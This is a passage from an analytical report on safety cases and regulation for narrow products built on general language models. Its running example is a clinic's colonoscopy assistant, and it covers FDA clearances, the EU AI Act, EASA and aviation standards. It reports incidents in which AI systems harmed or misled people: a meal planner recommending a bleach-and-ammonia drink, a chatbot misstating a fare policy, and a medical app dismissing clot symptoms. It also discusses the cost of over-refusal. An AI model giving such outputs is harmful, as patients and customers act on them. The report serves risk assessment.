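Emde and colleagues acknowledge that this sum is intractable, so they collect a finite set of forbidden texts, calculate the limit for each, and report the highest. In their example, a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one response from such a set per year should aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That is low enough for a single response, because ten requests a second is about 315 million a year. But if the set contained 10,000 responses, each with a limit of 10⁻⁹, the limits together would allow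 about 3,000 forbidden responses a year.

### The cost in refusals

They tested the method in three domains:

| Permitted domain | General model | Size of the guide | Examples of forbidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million parameters | News on other subjects, film reviews |
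| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million parameters | Questions on other subjects, such as geography |

With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted text, 95% of the forbidden samples in each of the three domains had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. The remaining 5% matter because a certificate for the whole set depends on the sample with the highest limit. In the medical domain, lowering the limit to 10⁻⁵ for every forbidden sample meant rejecting 15% of permitted answers.

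They also used PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, to measure how useful the system remained. They counted an answer only if it was correct and the system would have let it through.

| Limit on each forbidden sample | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

If 15% of the supplier's 200,000 chats a year ended in an unnecessary refusal, each of the 40 clinics would have about two extra calls a day, which a nurse could probably handle. At the stricter limit, the system loses about a third of its correct answers, and few clinics would accept that. Allowing more than one try recovers some of the lost answers, and the limit grows only in proportion to the number of tries, T.

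The method requires the probability that the general model gives to its own reply, so suppliers who build on a closed model may be unable to use it if the provider doesn't disclose that probability. The tests also used small, old models, and a better guide might reject fewer good answers.

The medical test used forbidden texts that had nothing to do with medicine. It is good evidence that the method can keep a medical assistant from discussing unrelated subjects such as geography, which supports part of the unused-function claim. But the test did not cover the clinic's most dangerous replies, which are about medicine.

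### Wrong answers in permitted language

Emde and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tax advice. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often a tax report is due, but bad advice on how often to shower. The guide can't distinguish the two cases because its input doesn't include the question. The limit holds for every prompt for the same reason, so a supplier can't add the question to the guide's input and keep the guarantee.

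The clinic's equivalent is "Yes, take it." This is a good reply to a patient who asks whether to drink the second dose of laxative, but it could be fatal to a patient who asks about the usual 20 units of insulin. If the reply is five tokens long and the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻², then with k = 3 the limit on the reply's probability is 2¹⁵ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 32, which restricts nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

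Emde and colleagues suggest training the general model to repeat the subject in its answer. Suppose it writes "Yes, take your insulin as usual" in eight tokens, and the guide gives "insulin" a probability of only 2⁻¹⁵ and the other seven 2⁻² each. Then G(y) = 2⁻²⁹ and the limit is 2²⁴ × 2⁻²⁹, or 1 in 32. The real probability may be far lower, but the certificate guarantees only this limit. Reducing k to 1 would lower the limit to 2⁻²¹, the supplier's target, for this one wording. The check would then reject any reply to which the general model gives, on average, more than twice the guide's probability per token. That would probably include most of the general model's good answers, because it is much larger than the guide and has the question as input.

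The guide is also likely to give "No, don't take your insulin" about the same probability. Emde and colleagues say that it usually can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Either answer could be dangerous, depending on the patient.

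## What regulators have approved and what has gone wrong in use

Regulators have already ruled on products that contain foundation models. Most of the public record comes from the FDA in the United States, which lets most AI devices onto the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, called the predicate. Full approval, which the FDA requires for the riskiest devices, is harder to get, though people often use "approved" for both.

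### Marks on an X-ray or a written report

The FDA has cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, software built on a foundation model. The clearance was announced on 16 September (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The software detects suspected abnormalities on a chest X-ray and marks where they are. These include lung nodules and pneumothorax (air that has leaked out of the lung into the chest), according to Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026). The software assists radiologists, who still read the images.

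DeepHealth owns the foundation model and calls it "broadly trained", but the breadth seems to be within medical imaging. Hall mentions training on a large volume of chest X-rays, and nothing suggests that the model can do non-medical tasks such as drafting contracts. The output is also fixed, so the product resembles the polyp classifier more than the clinic's assistant. Hall gives no accuracy figures, so the announcement is evidence of the kind of design the FDA will clear, not of how well this one works. Aidoc's rib fracture software, which also runs on a clinical foundation model and helps radiologists decide which scans to read first, was cleared earlier, according to a company announcement carried by The ICE Community.

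Harrison.ai's software uses the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history to draft a report for the radiologist to edit. In November 2026 it received a Breakthrough Device Designation, which gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review but does not permit it to sell the device. The company states in its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that the software is for investigational use only and that 16% of devices with the designation have reached the market.

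In a pilot study, showing radiologists the draft cut their reporting time by 49%. In the company's own tests on 14 kinds of finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. These results are promising, but the release doesn't report how many abnormalities the drafts invented, or how many they left out that a radiologist working alone would have caught. The radiologist is responsible for catching the model's mistakes and may catch fewer when spending half as long on each report, though some of the time saved is presumably just typing.

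Harrison.ai's base models are also specific to radiology, so the main difference from Chest XRay is the free text. Two other report-drafting tools received the same designation earlier in the year. They are Cognita's (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*) and Aidoc's, which would cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

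The FDA can clear a product that produces written reports. Reuter (2026), in *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports*, describes a cleared tool that finds and characterises lesions on breast ultrasound scans and automates the report. Software can automate a report by filling in standard phrases, without a model composing the text.

### An insulin product that talks to patients

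UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, is much closer to the clinic's assistant. Patients talk to it by voice or chat, and it tells them how much insulin to take, which the clinic's assistant must not do. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc's maker calls it the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models.

UpDoc's intended use is narrow. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes it as a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The software's Conversation Service talks to the patient, and the software computes the next dose from the clinician's settings.

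The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes two further limits. A single adjustment can change the dose by at most 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Unlike the clinic's assistant, UpDoc therefore has a fallback that ordinary code can carry out.

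If a patient who takes 20 units reports a morning reading of 110 and the conversation software records 210, the calculation may be correct and still raise a dose that should have stayed the same. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, therefore puts the greatest risk in extracting the right facts from the conversation and passing them on, rather than in inventing a dose. The 20% limit would cap the new dose at 24 units, and the clinician sets an interval of 3 to 10 days between increases, so a single misheard number can do only limited harm. The system lock also depends on correct extraction, because it works only if the software recognises "I've been a bit wobbly since lunch" as a symptom.

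The public documents give no error rate for this step. UpDoc submitted software and cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but its summary states that "No clinical testing was performed." Innolitics mentions an earlier randomised trial at Stanford of a voice-based system for managing insulin, but that trial doesn't measure the errors of the cleared version. The documents also don't explain what would stop the conversational part from adding its own advice when it reads out the dose. The unused-function claim covers the sentences around the dose as well, and the fixed calculation protects only the dose itself.

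The FDA agreed in advance to certain later changes, provided that the dosing logic stays deterministic (the same inputs always give the same dose). One permitted change is support for languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, which the decision summary lists as a user interface enhancement. That classification would be reasonable for an ordinary app, but adding a language may be a bigger change for a language model, given how much refusal rates varied between languages in Lei and colleagues' trial.

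| Product | Base model | What the user receives | US status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest XRay | DeepHealth's own, apparently for medical images | Marks showing suspected abnormalities | Cleared |
| Harrison.ai's draft reporting | The company's own, for radiology | Free text that a radiologist edits | Investigational only |
| UpDoc | General language models, according to press reports from 2024 | A calculated dose, delivered in conversation | Cleared |

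### Has anyone authorised a general language model?

Whether US regulators have approved a product built on a general foundation model depends on what counts as one. When MedTech Dive, a trade publication, asked in September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services said the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with a generative AI component. That seems inconsistent with the UpDoc case.

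Both may be right, because the FDA may not call a device generative if the function it regulates is a calculation. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a language model that handles the conversation around a locked dosing algorithm, and the FDA put UpDoc in the same category as other drug dose calculators. Innolitics suggests that the company's June 2026 announcement may instead have referred to a newer version than the one in the public documents. It also cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc used GPT-4 and several Google models, whereas the FDA documents don't identify any language model. Most likely, the FDA has cleared a product that contains a general language model but hasn't accepted such a model's free text as the basis for treatment.

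In Europe, Freyer and colleagues searched the app stores and the web in November 2024 for health products built on language models. None of the 16 they listed had approval as a medical device in the EU or the US. At least one, Prof. Valmed, has since been certified in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, according to a 2025 announcement by its German maker. The product answers doctors' questions using a library of checked medical texts. A product that generates free text can therefore be certified in the EU, at least when the reader is a doctor and the answers come with sources to check.

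### What clearance is evidence of

Clearance means that a reviewer compared a device with its predicate and found the evidence sufficient for the stated use. It usually doesn't show that patients do better. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness and readmission to hospital.

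The other 1,354 aren't necessarily unsafe or untested. Manufacturers often test an image reader on old scans with known diagnoses, which is a sensible way to measure accuracy, and a tool that outlines an organ may never need a trial that measures deaths. But tests on old data can't show what doctors do with a mark on the screen. They show even less about a conversation, because what the patient types next depends on the software's last reply.

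A competitor's clearance is therefore weak evidence for the clinic's supplier. It would show that a reviewer had accepted an in-domain claim for a similar product. The reviewer may also have tested that product with an unexpected question about insulin, but that would depend on the submission, most of which is confidential.

### Examining a model like a doctor

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. On its page for the paper, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

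The paper still ties risk to what a product does. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes two scales, one for the clinical significance of the device's function and one for the device's autonomy. The autonomy scale starts with information that doesn't direct anyone to act and ends with fully autonomous action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The clinic's assistant would score low for explaining what "clear fluids" means and much higher for telling a patient to halve a dose, even though both outputs are text.

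The "competency-based assessment" has attracted the most attention. The FDA accepts that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, and borrows from how the medical profession judges doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. Katten divides the assessment into benchmarking outside the clinic and confirmation within it.

The comparison with doctors is partly helpful. Examiners can infer a good deal from a sample of a doctor's knowledge because they know a lot about people who pass. They have no such experience with language models, which can be as uneven as GPT-5 was at refusing exam questions and medical ones. A benchmark could therefore support the in-domain claim but provide little evidence about the boundary claim. Supervised practice would provide more, since a supervisor can see whether a trainee knows when to ask for help. Nurses could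 supervise the assistant by reading its drafts and counting the questions it should have passed to them.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

The FDA also suggests that developers of base models could voluntarily file information about them in a confidential "master file", which the agency would consult when it reviewed a device built on the model. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to the drug industry, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and that the company selling the device would remain responsible for it. Master files would help with the missing records that worried Onitiu and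 colleagues, but only if developers take part. Even then, the clinic's supplier, who has to write the risk analysis, wouldn't know everything the FDA knew about the model.

### Selling first and measuring later

The discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if it is monitored more closely afterwards. Whether this is a good idea depends on how often the device fails, because monitoring can reveal frequent failures sooner than it can confirm that a device is very safe. If the supplier's assistant gave a harmful answer in one of every 20,000 chats, its 40 clinics would see about ten a year, and careful monitoring could detect the problem within months. If the rate were one in 400,000, the first harmful answer would take about two years to appear on average, even though the assistant would be failing five times as often as the clinics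 will tolerate.

A pilot called TEMPO already works this way. Participating companies can sell certain digital health products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Innolitics expects the data to support a later application for Limbic's product. The exemption is meant to let the company gather evidence it doesn't yet have, so Innolitics goes too far in concluding that the FDA must already consider the evidence sufficient for sale. Until the results are in, the pilot is evidence of what risk the agency will tolerate, but not of whether the product is safe.

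The discussion paper received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports innovation, a position few of the others would oppose. People outside the industry told MedTech Dive that they wanted more monitoring and some control over ordinary chatbots, which the FDA doesn't regulate even when people ask them about their health. A patient who gets a refusal from a clinic's assistant can ask one of these chatbots instead.

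### Who is responsible in the EU

The EU's AI Act also bases most of its duties on what a system is for. It defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, so the term covers both an intended use and an ODD. A court or regulator can look for the intended purpose in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. A company therefore can't present its product as a doctor in the app store and rely on small print that describes it as entertainment.

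The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include products that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do, and systems for certain listed uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Their providers must manage risks from the intended purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. These duties might not apply to the clinic's assistant if it only explains a leaflet, but they probably would if its purpose included advice on insulin.

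Responsibility can shift when someone puts a general system to a new use. Suppose a hospital buys a general chatbot and sets it up to rank emergency patients. Under Article 25, this change of intended purpose makes the system high-risk and makes the hospital its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider loses that role for the new system but must supply information and reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The clinic's supplier, by contrast, is the provider from the start because it sells the assistant under its own name.

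Article 25 partly answers the objection that a product built on a general model has no stable use to assess, because it makes someone responsible for assessing each new use that an organisation adopts. It moves duties between organisations but doesn't affect the model's reply, so it doesn't help when a patient types a different question.

The act's rules were originally due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 and to products covered by other safety laws from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build on those models.

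### Recipes with bleach

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered a meal planner that used a general language model to turn leftover ingredients into recipes. *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create chlorine gas* (McClure, 2023) reported that when people typed in household products, the planner proposed an "aromatic water mix" made with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when combined. It recommended the mix as a refreshing drink. The company replied that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately.

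It was partly right, since most of these users were probably doing it for fun. But such jokes are foreseeable when the public can type anything into a text box, and the same weakness could affect someone who enters a cleaning product by its brand name. The planner stayed within its function, because it was asked for a recipe and wrote one. It failed to meet the condition that the ingredients be food, which was so obvious that perhaps nobody had written it down. A topic filter would have allowed the request because it was about cooking, whereas a menu of permitted ingredients would have blocked it with very little effort.

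### Wrong answers to the right questions

Air Canada's chatbot failed on a question it was there to answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

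It hasn't been established that the chatbot used generative AI, although the case is often cited as a generative AI failure. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Whatever the software was, the case is a good example of a failed in-domain claim, because the question was in scope and no method of keeping a model in scope would have prevented the error. The chatbot's reply also included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal didn't think Moffatt should have had to check one part of the airline's website against another. Likewise, the clinic shouldn't expect a link to its leaflet to make up for a wrong answer about the laxative.

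Freyer and colleagues found a more dangerous example in a blood pressure app with an estimated 5 million downloads. Its "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4 and introduced itself as a specialist, such as a cardiologist, although the app opened with a disclaimer. The researchers posed as a patient and described chest pain, breathlessness, anxiety and nausea after a long flight. These symptoms can signal a blood clot in the lung, which needs emergency treatment. The app suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise.

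This was one of three invented cases, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers didn't report harm to any real patient. But the answer was within what the app offered to do. Its developer had taken a general model, given it a title and skipped the assessment that EU law requires for such a product. A narrower intended use would have made the app easier to assess, but that wouldn't have helped if the developer still skipped the assessment.

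### Closing the freeways to Waymo

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (*Fortune*, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

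Most public information about Waymo's base model comes from the company. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes its own foundation model, which supports its driving software, its simulator and the system that evaluates its driving. One component interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo developed it with Google's general model Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data. The cars run smaller models that learned from Waymo's large one. A general model therefore contributed to the system, but blaming the component developed with Gemini for what happened at the construction site would be a guess.

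The case is better evidence about ODDs. A construction closure is a standard example of a condition that a freeway system might exclude. The cars failed to recognise it and stop safely, so the boundary claim failed. Waymo calculated that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Cars with such a good average can still handle a rare situation badly, because it accounts for so few of the miles.

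The remedy was to narrow the ODD, as Hawkins advises. This was possible because a freeway is easy to define and a car can plan a route that avoids it. The problem was also easy to notice because highway patrol officers were standing in the road. If the clinic's assistant tells a patient to skip insulin, the patient may feel ill the next morning and blame the laxative. The clinic would have to read the chat to discover the error, then decide which kinds of question the assistant should stop answering.

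## What a safety case for such a product has to show

Nobody appears to have published a complete safety case for a narrow product built on a general model. The closest thing to a template is in NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a handbook page that covers language models and other foundation models. NASA asks each project for an AI safety case that sets out the hazards, mitigations, operating conditions and remaining risk. It also warns that "No provable means yet exists" to certify AI for safety-critical roles, and recommends keeping AI out of them unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and risk controls.

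NASA lists what to include but leaves the argument to each project, so the clinic's supplier would have to write its own.

### The argument as a tree

Safety engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. The certifier has to accept the claim at the top. The claims beneath it must together establish it, and each needs evidence. The tree also has to describe one specific product. Suppose the supplier chooses the free-text design, in which a general model writes each reply, a second model reads it, and the clinic's fixed texts replace anything doubtful.

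- Top claim: this version of the assistant gives no more than one harmful answer in 2 million chats, with adult patients who have a booking, write in English and are in the week before a colonoscopy, while a nurse is on duty.
  - In-domain claim: answers about diet, the laxative and arrival are correct.
    - Evidence: clinicians' review of the leaflet, and graded replies to real patients' questions.
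    - Strongest doubt: the questions come from patients who were writing to clinic staff, and people may write differently to a machine.
  - Boundary claim: the assistant recognises out-of-scope requests and passes them to a nurse, who deals with them in time.
    - Evidence: tests with questions about medicines, including in long chats, and records of how quickly nurses answer.
    - Strongest doubt: an unusual message misleads both models.
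  - Unused-function claim: nothing else the base model can write harms a patient.
    - Evidence: proof that the model lacks the capability, or that no harmful text can reach the patient, or that it does so rarely enough.
    - Strongest doubt: the model adds dosing advice to a good answer about apple juice, and the second model lets it through.

The three branches share one target. If wrong answers about the laxative use up half of it, the other two branches together can produce at most one harmful answer in 4 million chats.

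### Writing down the doubts

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. In a method called eliminative argumentation, the developer looks for defeaters and tries to remove them one by one, and confidence in the claim grows as the doubts disappear. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, describe three parts that a defeater needs. For the clinic's nurse they might be:

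- What: the rota puts a nurse on duty, but nobody may pick up the phone.
- Where: the boundary claim, which relies on the nurse.
- Why: a patient who gets no answer has to decide alone about tonight's insulin.

Phone records could largely settle whether nurses answer transferred patients within ten minutes. If they did so for 490 of the last 500, the supplier has to find out what happened to the other ten. It could then pay for a second line, narrow the ODD to the hours when nurses always answered in time, or leave the doubt in the safety case for the certifier to judge.

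The possibility that both models will fail on the same message is harder to resolve. Testing the second model on the assistant's real mistakes reduces this doubt but can't remove it, because the next unusual message may not resemble earlier ones. A safety case should acknowledge the remaining doubt and quantify the risk it adds.

Experts may not agree on which doubts deserve attention. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed scores from an earlier study in which two reviewers rated 171 defeaters. A language model had written them for the safety cases of a car's adaptive cruise control and a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same score (0, 1 or 2) in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Given how often each reviewer used each score, they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement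 beyond chance, was therefore

κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

A kappa of zero means the two reviewers agreed no more than they would by chance. Both gave mostly top marks, which makes a high kappa difficult to reach, and they scored how clearly each defeater was expressed, not whether the doubt was justified. The result is still a reason to have more than one person review the supplier's list. Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a classifier to do the scoring. It is more consistent than the reviewers, but it was trained on their scores, so it provides no independent evidence of which doubts are good.

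UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, makes developers look for doubts more systematically. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes in arguments, and the developer has to address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. Independent assessors then review the safety case. Once the vehicle is on the road, the developer tracks measurements called safety performance indicators. If one crosses its threshold, a claim in the safety case may no longer be true.

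The standard wasn't written for chatbots, but the supplier can borrow its indicators. Harmful answers are too rare to track, so the supplier needs to track a more frequent event, such as how many replies per 10,000 chats the second model blocks for dosing advice. If that number doubles in a week, either the patients or the model has changed, and the supplier should find out which before relying on the old tests again.

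### Removing a function or cutting it off

Ordinary software also contains many functions that a particular product doesn't need. A developer can remove such a function, make it unreachable or show that it is harmless.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, covers both removing unused code and making it unreachable. Dead code is there by mistake, serves no requirement and can never run, and the developer has to remove it. Deactivated code is there on purpose but isn't meant to run in a particular aircraft, such as an unused library function or an option for another customer. The developer may keep deactivated code after showing, through analysis and tests, that it can't run by accident.

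Developers find both kinds by running tests based on the requirements and recording which parts of the program ran. They then have to explain every part that didn't run. This works because each line of code has a place in the program and can be traced to a requirement.

The same measurement would be useless for most language models. A single message about soup passes through nearly all of a typical model's weights, so one test would show full coverage and no unused parts. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but the parts don't correspond neatly to subjects like insulin. NASA accepts that traditional code coverage does not apply to AI. The underlying problem, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides on their draft aviation standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is that the machine develops the low-level design, and nobody can trace it directly to what the product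 needs to do.

The supplier can't identify the part of the model that writes dosing advice, delete it and show the certifier that it has been removed. Unlearning and data filtering can weaken the capability, sometimes greatly, but the only evidence that it is gone is that attempts to restore it have failed.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, nevertheless wants something like the treatment of deactivated code. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it expects a developer who buys a trained model to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them, but it gives no method. The requirement makes sense for a vision model with one output for aircraft and another for birds, because engineers can disconnect the output for birds. A language model produces all its text through the same output, one token at a time, so engineers cannot disconnect an unused function in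 this way.

The supplier can come closest to disconnecting an output by letting the model choose only among the clinic's 61 fixed texts. This is the most convincing support the supplier could offer today for the unused-function claim, but it is not available with the free-text design.

### Showing that a function is harmless

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, is less strict about functions that a device doesn't need. A manufacturer can leave unused functions in a third-party component, which the standard classes as "software of unknown provenance", as long as it controls the risks. The manufacturer has to record the component's exact version, state what the device needs from it and identify the hardware and software it requires. If a failure of the component could contribute to a hazard, the manufacturer also has to check any list of known faults that the supplier publishes.

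This suits a component such as a database, which does nothing until other code calls it and whose faults other users have often already reported. But a base model may use any of its abilities in any reply. Its developer may publish test results, but these are unlikely to include a tendency to mention what most people do with their insulin. The clinic's supplier would have to keep its own list of faults, starting with those its testers find.

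IEC 62304 might not apply to the assistant. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026), a language model for patients is likely to count as medical device software if its intended purpose is to inform treatment decisions, but may not if it gives general health information. The ban on dosing advice therefore helps keep the assistant outside medical device law. A certifier might reasonably ask for the IEC 62304 analysis anyway, because the assistant stays outside that law only as long as the ban works.

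In the free-text design, the developer has to show that the unused functions are harmless by counting harmful replies with the guard in place. The mathematical limit on outputs is too weak for sentences about medicines, so the safety case needs either the 6 million test chats without a harmful reply or an argument that fewer are enough.

### Training data that match the ODD

Tracing code to requirements isn't enough in machine learning, where the training data largely determine what the program does. EASA therefore adds a process called learning assurance, which extends the checks to the data and the training:

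1. The developer defines the ODD as a set of parameters with ranges, such as the brightness of a camera image.
2. It sets requirements for the data, including their origin, accuracy and completeness, how well they represent actual use, and how far the training and test data must be independent of each other.
3. It collects training and test data in accordance with the ODD.
4. After training, it confirms that the test data cover the whole ODD and that the performance tests cover all pairs of ODD parameters.

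In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) worked through the early steps for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The system's operating conditions are quantities such as speeds and angles, so a developer can see which ranges the data cover and generate examples to fill the gaps. Werner also notes that EASA sets objectives but gives no guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them.

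The clinic's supplier could copy the check on pairs. The clinic's table of triggering conditions gave 4.5 million combinations, but a well-planned set of about 15,000 chats (300 medicines × 50 leaflets) can include every pair of values at least once. This would reveal a failure that depends on a particular medicine in a particular language. It could miss a failure that also needs a long chat, and it would not test conditions missing from the table.

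The training data are a bigger problem. The base model's provider collected text about nearly everything, and almost none of it came from patients preparing for a colonoscopy. The assistant probably needs that breadth to understand how patients write. EASA allows a model's ODD to be wider than the system's operating conditions if that improves performance, but only exceptionally and for one or a few parameters. A language model's training data are wider than those conditions in almost every respect.

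So even the provider couldn't show that its training data match the clinic's ODD, and the supplier usually can't find out what the data were. This also weakens the supplier's own tests, because the supplier can't show that its test data are independent of the training data, as EASA wants. Hospitals put their bowel-preparation leaflets on public websites, so the base model may well have learned from them. If testers use questions from those leaflets, the model could do well from memory. Private chats from past patients are less likely to have been in the training data, though only the provider can check.

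### What EASA accepts for a bought model

EASA has anticipated part of this problem. A developer that buys a finished model has to collect only test data, which should match its own ODD, and can rely on the seller's documentation for several objectives about the training. If that documentation is inadequate, the developer has to meet those objectives itself, which it cannot do if it rents a closed model. The developer also has to compare the conditions the model was made for with those of the new product, which is difficult when a provider offers its model for almost any use.

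Fine-tuning brings back most of the requirements. EASA expects the developer to manage the new training data and meet all the objectives for the learning process. The clinic's supplier could do much of this for its own examples, since it chose the chats and knows where they came from. But those chats are a tiny part of what the model has learned. EASA's example of reusing a trained model involves early layers that detect edges and colours, which are useful for many tasks. A language model's earlier training contributes far more, including the dosing advice that the supplier wants to keep from patients.

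AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, would judge AI by its role in the whole system and not regulate the model itself, which would avoid the question of training data. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, says a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Which position is better for the assistant depends on its design. If the model only picks one of 61 texts, a certifier can learn most of what matters by reading the texts and measuring how often the model picks the wrong one. If the model writes freely, nobody can read all its possible replies in advance, and knowing how it was trained would help to predict them.

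Neither position has yet led to finished rules for language models in aircraft. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA's November 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. EASA (2026) has since released for comment a third version of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

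The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE is narrower. As of August 2025 it covered only models that are trained by supervised learning and don't change during use, and only functions up to development assurance level C. Aviation normally requires a higher level for a function whose failure could kill even a few people on board. A wrong insulin dose can kill a patient, so by that measure the assistant would be outside the draft's scope even if its model qualified. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

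ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and adds that developers should specify, check and maintain their data sets. A carmaker that buys a pretrained model can do this for the data it adds, but needs the provider's help with the pretraining data.

### Evidence that only the provider has

The car industry already has an arrangement for parts whose makers don't know which car will use them. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The maker of a brake controller might assume that the car will respond to a fault signal within 50 milliseconds, and design and test the controller on that basis. The carmaker then has to check that its car responds in time. If it doesn't, one of them has to change something or show that the difference doesn't matter.

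A model provider could also write down assumptions for health products, for example that a guard checks every reply, but it is harder to see what the provider could promise in return. The brake controller's maker can state what the part will do if the assumptions hold. The model provider could at best state how often the model gives dosing advice under certain instructions. In the trials of system prompts, such rates varied greatly between products, so the supplier would still have to test its own product.

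The provider also has evidence that the supplier can't produce. It can search the training data for the supplier's test questions. It may know which failures other customers have reported, and it knows what it changed between two versions. The supplier should try to get a contractual right to this information. It should also seek confirmation that the provider's published tests used the same weights and settings as the service the supplier rents, since a good safety result may otherwise come from a slightly different model.

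A confidential file for the regulator, as the FDA has suggested, would give the certifier some of this evidence without showing it to the supplier. The supplier's tree would then contain evidence that the supplier can't read, so the certifier would have to look for defeaters against it.

### When the base model changes

EASA has worked out which of its objectives apply again after each of several kinds of change to an approved product. Three of these changes have close equivalents for the assistant. Replacing the base model is a larger change, and the last row of the table shows the result of applying the same reasoning to it.

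| Change | What the supplier can keep | What it needs again |
|---|---|---|
| Another clinic starts using the assistant | Model design and data requirements | Test data and performance tests for the new clinic's patients |
| The assistant also explains preparation for a gastroscopy | Very little | Nearly everything, from the ODD onwards |
| The provider runs the same weights on different chips | Evidence about the training | Tests on the new chips |
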